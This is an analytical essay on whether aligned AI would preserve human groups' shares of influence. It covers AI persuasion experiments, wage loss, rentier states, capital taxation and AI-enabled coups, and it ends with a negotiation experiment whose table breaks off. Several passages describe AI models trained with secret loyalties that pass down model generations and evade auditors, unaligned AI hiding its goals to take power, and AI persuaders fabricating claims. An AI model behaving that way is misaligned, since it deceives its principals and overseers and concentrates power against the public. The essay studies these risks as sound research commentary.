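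In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. But most of the effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people from the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation therefore seems unlikely to change someone's values permanently. The researchers did not test repeated conversations, and all the persuaders were strangers to the participants.

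The results support Christiano's worry that people are open to manipulation, but they are weaker evidence on whether some values spread more easily than others. They also come from comparing AI with humans, whereas groups with comparable AI would all have a fast and well-informed advocate. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but also that the companies supplying the AI could decide which positions it will argue for. Those companies would gain influence even if everyone had equal access to their systems.

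Another finding suggests that honesty could be a disadvantage. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up. A group that lets its AI invent facts may therefore have more arguments to use, with little penalty. Rivals that insist on the truth can't copy this without giving up something they care about.

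### Threats and gambles

A small group can sometimes gain by threatening to destroy what everyone is competing for. Christiano imagined a world in which 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, risking their 1% share for the chance to gain another 49 percentage points. The majority can't credibly make the same threat, because it would be risking its 99% to gain the last 1%.

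The majority may do better by refusing. It gets 50% if it gives in and 99% if it refuses, unless the minority carries out the threat, so refusing is better on average as long as the chance of that is below about 49.5%. But a majority that cared a great deal about avoiding extinction might give in at a much lower risk, and the minority could exploit that caution. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this kind of bargaining because it assumes a fixed total. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem was, but could imagine it being "a big deal".

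Human groups could make such threats against one another even if they had aligned AI. Aligned AI might make the threats more effective, since an AI that reliably does what its principal wants would also carry out the principal's threat. Finnveden noted that small groups could also gain without making threats. Everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, but a small group has less reason to help pay for it. If larger groups pay anyway, the small one can spend its money on competing with them.

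Some groups may also take risks that others would refuse. Suppose the firm that triples its money every year can do so only by running a 5% annual risk of destroying the world. After ten years there is about a 60% chance that the world still exists, and if it does, the cautious investor has under 2% of the combined wealth. The investor could keep up only by taking similar risks, which would make everyone less safe.

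Christiano did not think recklessness was a large problem. He expected extinction to be much easier to cause deliberately than by accident, so he worried more about people trying to cause it. Dai pointed out that such people exist, such as those who want to end all life to end suffering, and that they could build AI with the same goal. Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage over people who need the world to survive. Both problems apply to human groups with aligned AI, because alignment does not determine how much risk a principal is willing to take.

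### Wanting other things too

Most people don't devote everything they have to influencing the distant future, because they also want to enjoy their lives now. Christiano considered a case in which humans have 99% of the world's resources but devote only a tenth of them to the future, while an unaligned AI has 1% and devotes all of it. The humans then devote 9.9% of the world's resources to the future and the AI devotes 1%, so the AI's share of long-term influence is 1/10.9, or about 9%.

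He argued that this gives the AI only a one-time advantage. We can treat each person's resources as two funds, one for the present and one for the future. Once people have set the second fund aside, it can grow as fast as the AI's money. The AI would keep its 9%, though a majority could take some of that back by taxing savers.

This works only if people do not draw on the future fund. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year, and the AI reinvests everything while the humans keep spending half of what they earn. The humans' resources then grow by 2.5% a year and the AI's by 5%, so the difference in saving has become a difference in growth rates, which is the more dangerous kind of advantage. If the AI starts with 1% of the total, it has about 10% after a century and more than half after two.

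Human groups differ in how much they save, so the same thing could happen between them. A family trust that never spends its capital would gradually outgrow a community that uses its income to look after its members, even if both had excellent aligned AI. The community's AI could warn it, but could not change the result unless the community decided to live differently. The community would lose its share of influence while getting what it wanted, so it is debatable whether we should call this a failure.

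Some people also object to certain ways of gaining resources, and they will fall behind if a ruthless method they refuse to use works better. Christiano wrote that strong scruples probably do break the assumption unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. Dai suggested that the best way to gain resources might involve running vast numbers of computer processes that suffer, and that an unaligned AI might choose such a method precisely because humans would refuse to copy it. Christiano was not sure that this would be possible. He expected people's present desires to be mostly compatible with gathering resources and defending themselves, but he was not confident.

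Christiano also lists changes in values between generations. He regarded these as the most obvious failure of strategy-stealing in the past, since people could not make their descendants share their particular hopes. Such changes would affect human groups with or without aligned AI, but they worried him less than other changes in values, partly because later generations may be wiser. He also mentioned that civilizations like ours may exist inside simulations. He thought this could make the best strategies very strange but saw no obvious way it would break the assumption, and there seems to be no reason to expect it to favor one human group over another.

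### Whether the assumption is a useful default

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, accepted most of Christiano's list but drew the opposite conclusion. In a comment on *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety*, he wrote that Christiano's essay should have ended by calling the assumption "more-or-less totally false" and not worth people's time. He found it plausible that if humans and unaligned AI could use the same strategies, each side would keep its share. But he thought an unaligned AI could start wars, spread pandemics, cause food shortages or even remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, while humans could do much less to harm it. Disagreements, laws and taboos would also slow people down, and the alignment tax might leave them with weaker AI.

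Byrnes and Christiano disagree partly about how large the failures would be. Christiano, who was willing to treat the assumption as a default, thought several would probably be minor, including recklessness and the difficulty of coordinating, and he was most concerned about alignment itself. This may be too optimistic, because even a small failure matters if it gives one side a slightly higher growth rate for long enough. But some failures, such as the AI's dependence on infrastructure, would hurt the AI, and we can't tell from a list how they would balance out.

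They also disagree about what the assumption is for. Hubinger nominated Christiano's essay for a review of the forum's best posts because, he said, the ways the assumption fails show which problems people need to solve. The assumption can be useful for that even if it is false, so Byrnes's advice not to spend time on it seems too strong. But his prediction of what would happen if humans had to compete with unaligned AI looks more convincing than Christiano's.

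Some of Byrnes's reasons are weaker between human groups, since everyone needs oxygen and groups that all use aligned AI would all bear the alignment tax. But Christiano's main safeguard, the power of a majority to stop a minority, is also weaker. It could protect humanity from an AI with 1% of the world's resources, but it would not protect a human group with 5% from a coalition with 60%. The small group could not stop the coalition from using a strategy the small group couldn't copy, and the coalition could use its majority power to take the small group's share.

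## What happens to influence that comes from work

A group that could copy every strategy its rivals used would still need something to invest. Most people's main resource is their work. They can save part of each wage, but they can't give an AI their future wages to invest, and they will never receive those wages if AI does the work instead.

In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano set out a deliberately simple model of how influence lasts. People use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls the resources also controls what they produce. If everyone reinvests everything, the world gets richer but each person's share stays the same. If some people spend instead, their share shrinks until patient investors own nearly everything. Someone who started with 1% of the world's resources and kept reinvesting could hold at least 1% for a very long time.

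Christiano thought this simple model described history poorly. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. His main explanation was that the most important resources are people, and nobody can own or control the next generation of them. But machine intelligence might make the model much more accurate. Once cheap AI had driven wages below what a person needs to live on, value would lie in machines, land, natural resources and ideas, which their owners can control. Influence might then "crystallise" and stay with the same holders for a very long time. He found this plausible but was far from certain.

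If he was right, copying a rival's strategy would preserve shares best in a world where human work had no economic value. But those would be shares of capital, and most people's share of capital is much smaller than their share of income.

### An example with and without wages

Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of all income goes to workers as wages and 40% to the owners of capital, such as shares, land and machines. The poorer 90% of people earn 70% of the wages and own 30% of the capital.

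| Share of total income | Poorer 90% | Richer 10% |
|---|---|---|
| From wages | 42% | 18% |
| From capital | 12% | 28% |
| Total while people work | 54% | 46% |
| Total once wages vanish | 30% | 70% |

If everyone then gets an equally good aligned AI, follows the same investment strategy and saves the same fraction of their income, all fortunes grow at the same rate. Copying the strategy therefore preserves the new shares rather than restoring the old ones, and the poorer 90% still have 30% a century later.

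The poorer 90% might still be better off. If total income grew by 80%, their 30% would buy as much as their 54% did before, and any further growth would make them richer. But they would be bidding against much richer people for anything in limited supply, including land and political attention. The loss would also be very uneven, because a nurse with no savings would lose their entire income while a retired couple living on dividends would lose none.

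This holds even if wages don't disappear suddenly. With these figures, the share of the poorer 90% falls by four points for every ten percentage points of income that move from labour to capital.

Workers could try to buy capital while they still had wages. Suppose all capital is worth five years of national income. To raise their share of it from 30% to 54%, the poorer 90% would have to buy capital worth 1.2 years of national income, which is more than two years of their total earnings. If they saved an extra fifth of their income, this would take about eleven years, or longer if their buying raised prices. The richer 10% would also have to sell. So people can turn influence from work into more lasting influence, but only if they start early and can afford to save.

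The example also assumes that wages would vanish. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain that this would happen only if AI and robots could replace nearly all human work. As long as some work still needs people, adding machines makes those workers more valuable, just as someone with spare hammers gains more from a second pair of hands than from another hammer. Labour's share of income could even rise if AI made most things cheap and people spent more on whatever still required a human.

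The evidence so far fits the picture of capital as a tool that needs a worker, like a hammer. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They expect this to change when robots and computers can do everything that workers do, because each new robot would then be useful without a person to operate it. We can't use the old estimates to predict whether or when that will happen.

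By late 2026 there was no sign that wages in general were disappearing, though economists disagreed about whether AI was already making it harder for young people to find work in the most exposed occupations.

### Why firms and governments need people

People who lost their wages might also lose the attention of those who run firms and governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Economies and states have also always needed people to function, so their leaders have had to keep people alive, trained and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

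The economic argument starts from the circular flow of money. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply people who have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

Earlier machines did not break this circle, because they took over particular tasks and workers moved to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. An AI that can do both leaves workers with fewer jobs to move to. A firm that kept its human staff would have to compete with firms whose AI workers run without rest, can be copied for the price of computing power, and aren't subject to payroll taxes or safety rules. Expectations could speed this up, because employers and students have little reason to invest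 in training for a job they expect AI to take over. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives firms another reason to use AI.

As wages fell, workers would spend less, and firms would turn to whoever still had money. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people live well on investments or government payments but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities become unaffordable. In both cases, people would lose the economic pressure they can apply today, because striking doesn't hurt an employer that has already replaced the strikers and a boycott does little if the people boycotting were hardly buying anything.

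Workers might get little warning of a fall in wages. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Anyone planning to buy capital before the collapse would most need to save while pay was good, when saving would seem least urgent.

The argument about states is similar. Governments have needed people to run the economy, pay taxes and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly for the view that this need made institutions more responsive. A government that wants skilled workers has a reason to build schools. In South Korea and Taiwan, authoritarian governments made this kind of investment, which helped bring about democracy two generations later.

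If AI companies came to supply most tax revenue, a government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer. It would also depend less on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters or taking away their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues think that losing economic influence and losing political influence would make each other worse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising in favor of replacing more of them, as the tobacco industry spent its money on shaping policy and public attitudes. Voters might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy before they lost it, but this would become harder as they needed it more.

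This argument about incentives leaves open how strong they are compared with law, habit and the vote. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies fund their pensions and politicians court them, which suggests that votes can protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who pay for those pensions through taxes and expect to retire themselves, so the example doesn't cleanly show what would happen in a society where hardly anyone works. The argument also requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this uninterrupted progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share.

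### The intelligence curse

Some states already get much of their money from the rents on a resource such as oil, rather than from their people's work. Economists and political scientists call them rentier states. They are the closest thing we have to evidence about governments that don't need taxpayers.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power. AI that replaced workers would remove the first reason. Governments would then have less to gain from schools, roads and fair courts, and companies would have less to gain from good pay. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" that often leaves countries with valuable minerals poorer and worse governed than others.

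One suggestion is to watch where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI companies came to supply a comparable share of another government's revenue, that government would be in a similar position.

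But rentier states differ greatly in how they treat people. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocratic ruler for decades. From 1995 to 2014, both received a little over $8,000 per person per year from natural resources. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period.

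Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money to stay in power when they face a credible threat of revolt. This fits most of the Gulf monarchies, and Oman especially. People can therefore still get a share when the government doesn't need their work, as long as it has reason to fear them. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from the intelligence curse. A ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make revolts easier to prevent.

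Norway is the more hopeful exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country ranks near the top of the world for human development. It had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil, with a competent civil service, little corruption and an active press. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti similarly found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this decline.

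How far this evidence applies to AI is uncertain. Drago and Laine think the AI version would be worse. Oil states still need people to run ministries and staff the army, and many are trying to develop other industries because their oil will run out or lose its value, whereas AI would keep getting better. On the other hand, an oil field has one owner and a fairly predictable value, while AI companies have competitors trying to sell something better or cheaper. Competition could lower their profits and pass more of the benefit to customers, which would leave less rent to capture.

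The record of oil states counts against the claim that people inevitably lose their influence when a government stops needing their work. But it gives little support to the claim that aligned AI would preserve each group's share of influence. Where people kept a share, they had strong institutions or could threaten the government, and a good investment strategy provides neither.

Even the good outcome could leave most people with little influence. In an earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine argued that labour-replacing AI would make existing powers more effective and more entrenched. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes his best case, which resembles a much richer, more unequal and almost unchanging Norway. Everyone lives well, but people without a lot of capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.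 Shares of influence might be very stable in such a world, but most people's shares would be close to zero.

### Whether people could live on capital

The strongest reply to the economic argument is that humans would still own capital. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and power, wrote in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that wages could fall to zero without reducing humanity's total income. If AI systems earned nothing for themselves, all income would go to the people who own capital. These owners would not need business skill, because superhuman AI could invest for them.

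Davidson also argued that if AI systems did earn wages, competition among a growing number of AI workers might push those wages down to the cost of running the machines, because companies can make more computing power quickly. If the wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. He also saw no reason why competition would force anyone to let AI own capital. A person could tell an AI to make as much money as possible, leave it entirely unsupervised and still own the proceeds.

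If the AI is aligned, this is a good answer to the claim that humans as a whole must lose their economic power when they stop working. It gives much weaker support to the claim that each group would keep its share. Davidson himself expected only a small fraction of people to own the capital, and economic power to become much more concentrated.

Trammell and Patel's figures for the United States show how large the change could be. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If everyone held the same mixture of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75 as wages disappeared. The highest income coefficient recorded in any country is 0.63, in South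 Africa in 2014.

In practice, people hold very different assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, usually their own homes. A modest house in Kansas City contributes nothing to an automated economy, and much of its value comes from being near other people and their jobs. Company shares are more likely to gain from automation, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is over 0.9. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at about 0.95, even if everyone paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction and earned the same return.

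Trammell and Patel don't expect everyone to save at the same rate or earn the same returns either. Rich people have tended to save more, and they have access to better investments. Some of the fastest growth happens in private companies, which usually accept money only from their founders, early employees and large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. When Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, the sultan of Oman could buy shares in the AI company xAI, but Americans could not buy them through an ordinary retirement account.

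An AI adviser could explain all this to a small investor and still be unable to change it. In the earlier example, suppose that the poorer 90% earn 5% a year on their capital, the richer 10% earn 6%, and everyone reinvests all their earnings. The poorer group's share would fall from 30% to about 21% in fifty years. AI might narrow the gap in returns by making it easier to pool small savings or to judge what a private company is worth. Trammell and Patel thought the gap was unlikely to close completely.

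### Keeping a share of a changing economy

A group that owns capital must still own the right kind to keep its influence, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital in most societies and controlled the governments too. Industry required enormous investment, so they seemed well placed to dominate it. Yet within one or two centuries they had become minor players, and in many countries this happened without violence.

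Millidge's explanation is that the form of capital changed. Farmland had been the main source of wealth, but factories and railways offered much higher returns, and people who built them could start small and overtake the landowners. The aristocrats could have kept up by selling land and investing in everything new, but it's hard to buy a share of everything when much of the growth comes from firms that don't exist yet, or that fund their own growth from profits and hardly need outside money. Even today, nobody can invest in every new technology company in Silicon Valley, let alone the whole economy.

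A reader of the essay on the forum LessWrong objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with one shared interest. This limits what we can learn from the comparison about humanity as a whole, but it makes the comparison more relevant to human groups, which also compete with one another. One aristocratic family could sell its land in time while another kept its land and lost its place to the first family or to a new industrialist.

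Millidge also argued that if newcomers capture any of the value from growth, the original owners' share will slowly shrink. Suppose that in each round of growth the original owners capture 99% of the value and newcomers capture 1%. After 69 rounds the original owners have half of the total, and after about 230 they have a tenth. He thought they capture less than half in practice. Even at 50%, they would have under 1% of the total after seven rounds. Faster growth would make the rounds shorter, so the original owners could quickly lose most of their share while becoming much richer.

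The newcomers Millidge had in mind were independent AI agents that build up capital of their own. An aligned AI would pass its gains to the person or company it works for, so his argument is a weaker reason to expect humanity as a whole to lose influence. He also saw little economic reason to build independent agents and recommended that people avoid creating them. But the argument also applies when the newcomers are people. If a few founders with excellent AI capture most of the value in new industries, everyone else's share shrinks.

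Owners may also have little say in how their companies are run. As Millidge pointed out, managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and a shareholder invested in thousands of companies has little reason to follow any one of them closely. A group that owned 30% of the world's capital through investment funds might receive 30% of the profits but much less than 30% of the influence.

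The law can protect human ownership more easily than human control. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable humans would have to own. This would make it clear who is responsible when an AI does harm and keep legal title to the company's assets with humans. But they expect such a company's goals to match those of its AI managers, which is good for an owner only if the managers are aligned with that owner.

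### Taxing AI and sharing the money

People who own little could still receive a share of the income through taxes. In the example, the poorer 90% have 30% of income once wages vanish. A flat tax of 40% on income from capital, shared equally among everyone, would bring them back to 54%. They would keep 18% of total income after tax, and their 90% of the revenue would add another 36%. A tax of 50% would give them 60%, more than they had when they worked.

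So redistribution could restore people's incomes at tax rates that are not unheard of today. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in some ways, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep much of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to think inherited fortunes are less deserved than high wages.

But a government payment doesn't give people the same kind of influence as a wage, because workers can withhold their work from an employer or a government that treats them badly. People who live on payments don't have that leverage, and the government can threaten to stop paying them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that state redistribution would solve the economic problem by making people depend more on the state, just as the state's reasons to look after them were weakening.

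Private property does not avoid this difficulty, because people who own shares or houses rely on the state to enforce their rights. This is already true, but a worker who loses their savings today can earn more. Someone who lived entirely on investments and lost them would have no way to recover. A group with a small army or none, and few allies in government, might therefore keep its 30% only as long as stronger groups chose to respect its property rights.

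Taxing capital also becomes harder if owners can move it abroad. Trammell and Patel explain how automation would make moving it easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its taxes. The investor can leave the existing machines where they are and put all new investment in the other country. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital as the high-tax one. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes no more than a year. Robot factories could also operate in places with few skilled workers, or perhaps at sea or in space.

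Other countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens have small economies. In a fully automated world, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined and ignore their demands. Trammell and Patel therefore think an effective tax would need strong international agreement, which would be especially hard to reach because breaking it would be so profitable. They hope AI could help countries monitor one another and make binding commitments, but they call this hope tenuous.

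Other writers question how much of this would come about. *Dos Capital* points out that the prediction assumes, among other things, that the world stays stable enough for families to pass on their wealth and that it continues to support humans at all. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero from the claim that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. Someone could accept the first claim and look for other remedies. Trammell and Patel themselves suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money, encouraging fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public, and requiring very rich people to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year.

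Their most relevant proposal for preserving influence is to redistribute capital itself and not only the income from it. People who receive shares have something their AI can invest, and a later government would find it harder to confiscate those shares than to cancel a payment. If a society did this before wages disappeared, strategy-stealing would at least begin from shares of influence closer to the ones people have now. Workers would also be in the strongest position to demand it then, because firms and governments would still need them.

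## Refusal, force and unequal access to AI

A group that can't copy a rival's strategy may still be able to stop the rival from using it. Christiano expected that a majority could do this to a minority that was causing harm. For example, if 1% of people began building a dangerous weapon, the other 99% could ban the project and enforce the ban without building one themselves.

For this to work, the majority has to notice the danger, agree on a response and act in time. Where attacking is much easier than defending, a small group that hides its plans could win before anyone else knew of the threat. The majority also has to be stronger, and large numbers don't guarantee that. Small groups have ruled large populations for much of history, but they have needed the help of many people, who could refuse.

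### Why rulers need people to obey

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from this dependence in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which examines how a few people could use AI to seize control of a state. They note that soldiers often refuse to take part in coups and officials sometimes reject orders they consider wrong.

A failed coup in Germany shows how much this can matter. On 13 March 1920, the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz used a naval brigade to occupy Berlin. They wanted to overthrow the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after the First World War. Most senior army commanders refused to send troops against other soldiers, so the government fled and the plotters controlled the capital.

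But they couldn't govern it. Millions of workers joined a general strike, which stopped the trains and newspapers and cut off much of Berlin's gas, water and electricity. Many senior civil servants would not take instructions from Kapp, and the central bank refused to give him money. The coup collapsed after five days.

People who can refuse orders may also use that freedom against a democracy. The commanders who would not fight the plotters had made the coup possible. In the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the strike grew into an armed workers' uprising. The restored government sent soldiers and irregular units against it, and they killed more than a thousand rebels.

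A ruler can also look for someone else who will carry out an order. In 1973, President Nixon ordered the US attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order. The refusals still hurt Nixon, because the public outcry forced him to accept a new prosecutor.

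### What changes when AI obeys

A ruler with obedient AI would not need to find willing people. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that they all obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Now suppose copies of one AI system replace the commanders, and the system has a 10% chance of refusing. The copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that they all obey is about 90%.

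During a coup, human commanders watch one another and often join whichever side seems likely to win, so coup leaders try to make their success look inevitable. But the leaders still have to persuade people of this, and people may change their minds halfway through.

AI workers would also make a general strike much less effective. If AI had run Berlin's power stations, railways and ministries in 1920, Kapp would have needed control of those systems rather than the cooperation of millions of people. Workers who had already lost the bargaining power that comes from wages and taxes would also lose the protection of being able to strike against a coup. After a coup, the new ruler could then replace the soldiers and officials who had supported it with AI, leaving nobody close enough to power to remove the ruler.

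Reliable obedience could also protect a government. An army of machines that always followed the law would have defended the elected ministers in 1920, when human commanders refused to. So the effect of replacing people with machines depends on whose orders the machines follow and which orders they reject.

### Orders that only one person can give

Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, considers AI that is better than top human experts at tasks such as planning, hacking and designing weapons. Heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies would be best placed to use it for a coup.

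One danger is that a country's leaders openly make AI loyal to themselves. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because it fears a rival. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle what they should do when the two conflict. The head of state could then give the robots illegal orders, and they would carry them out.

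Leaders may want such systems even if they aren't planning a coup, because loyal staff make it easier to get things done. It is also hard to specify what the systems should do instead. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what the law says. An AI may know too little to judge, and the people giving it orders could feed it false information.

A citizen with an equally capable aligned AI could not copy the head of state's strategy. The AI could explain how the head of state had gained control and help the citizen run for office. But robots that obey the commander-in-chief would ignore the same order from anyone else, and only one person can hold that office at a time.

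This is more serious than the difficulty Taylor noticed, that an agent far from a mineral deposit can't dig where its rival does. That agent can look for another deposit, but a country has only one national army. In the terms of Taylor's theorem, the game is not symmetric, because the result of an action depends on who takes it. Rivals could compete for the office while elections worked, but they would have no equivalent strategy once its holder could use the army to prevent elections.

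Better alignment doesn't remove the danger of an AI-assisted coup. Unaligned AI could also help with one if it hid its real goals. Forethought suggests that the coup's human leaders might succeed for a while, then lose power to the AI.

### Hidden loyalties

AI could also appear to serve an institution while secretly working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. If AI systems had replaced most of the company's researchers, the head could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, and the company might eventually sell secretly loyal systems to the army.

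A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. A secret loyalty is more flexible, because the model would look for ways to serve its real principal in situations nobody had planned for. When Forethought published its report in 2025, researchers could already train models to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Training a prominent commercial model to do this would have taken so much technical work that other people would probably have noticed.

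Automation would remove many of those witnesses. It is less clear whether auditors could replace them. They could test an AI's behaviour across a huge range of situations, study its internal activity and inspect its training data for signs of tampering. But a company might refuse to give them enough access, or its AI might hide a loyalty too well for the auditors' AI to find.

An ordinary user could not copy this strategy, because they don't train the AI that other people use. They might not know that they needed to respond. Suppose a government and its opposition both rely on one company's AI, and the AI secretly serves the company's chief executive. Neither would have an aligned adviser, even though the opposition would appear to have one as good as the government's.

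The public would gain little if a rival company planted a hidden loyalty of its own. It would be more useful for the companies' systems to check each other. Forethought therefore recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers. It warns that this protection would disappear if one developer was far ahead, or if a government merged the developers into a single project. Auditors might then have to rely on AI from the project they were investigating.

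### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A small group could also keep the most capable AI for itself. Executives or senior officials might cite security as a reason to limit access, then use the system to plan a coup, hack military equipment or design new weapons.

Hacking would be especially effective if many weapons shared the same software. A president with sole access to the best hacking system could disable some of the army's robots and use the others to impose martial law. In another scenario, a company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive orders the robots to make an army of small drones.

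Neither would necessarily need to defeat the whole army. Forethought cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces stayed out of the fight.

This advantage is easier to copy than an office, because other people could use the same AI if they had access to it. Opposition parties could ask it for political advice, and the army could use it to find and repair weaknesses in its robots. But access to the model would not give them the company's factories. They would also need access before the attack, and a group planning to seize power would have a strong incentive to delay that.

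Forethought's scenarios show how such coups could happen but not how likely they are. Several require an army to trust machines it has not tested well enough, or a company to build an enormous industrial base before anyone intervenes. Officials might notice and stop these attempts. But the scenarios do show that Christiano's fallback could fail even if every citizen had a good AI adviser, because the majority might depend on machines that only a few people could command.

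### What comparable AI would require

The share-preservation claim assumes that each group has AI of comparable quality, in proportion to its resources. This could fail even without a coup. A developer can use its newest model privately for months before releasing it, or reserve some of the model's abilities for approved customers. People who rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have to wait until somebody releases an equally good one.

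The number of copies matters as well. Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide largely because estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain differ by a factor of 10,000. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, almost five times as many as the average American worker.

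A person who can afford one copy of a model gets less help than a company that can afford a million. This alone doesn't break the premise, which allows for differences in wealth. If everyone paid the same price for computing power, a group with 1% of all money could run 1% of the world's AI workers. But developers can use their own systems at cost and charge everyone else more. Larger groups may also have an extra advantage if a million AI researchers working together can make discoveries that a hundred separate teams of ten thousand would miss.

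A delay in access matters more when AI is improving faster. Suppose the best private system doubles in ability every six months, by some useful measure, and everyone else gets each version six months late. The developer's AI is always twice as capable as theirs. If AI speeds up research so much that ability doubles every month, the same six-month delay makes the developer's AI 64 times as capable as everyone else's.

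The AI's speed could also let the developer do more with its lead. According to Forethought, an AI that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped could do a month of human thinking in a day. In six months, each copy could do about 15 years' worth. The advantage would be smaller wherever the AI had to wait for experiments, construction or other people.

Even a large lead in AI may be temporary, but it could cause other groups to lose influence permanently if the leader used it to seize power. A company that used its private AI to make better investments for six months would gain some money, but its competitors could then use the same methods. If it used those six months to take over the government, it could make sure that nobody else ever got access.

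People also have less chance to stop a coup than a gradual loss of influence. Davidson argued in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a gradual loss gives people time to understand what is happening and respond, perhaps with help from AI. By the time the danger of a coup is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and powerful people will be working to defeat any attempt.

### An experiment with unequal agents

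Smaller differences between AI systems can affect how much people gain from ordinary trade. To test this, the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees as volunteers in December 2025 and gave each of them $100 (*Project Deal*, 2026). Its AI model, Claude, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for them with the other volunteers' agents for a week. The volunteers could not intervene.

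Anthropic ran four versions of the market. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The volunteers did not know which model represented them or which of the four markets would count. Afterwards, they exchanged the goods that their agents had traded in one of the markets where everyone had Opus, which had produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

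The p-values below give the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the models were really equal. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Result with Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
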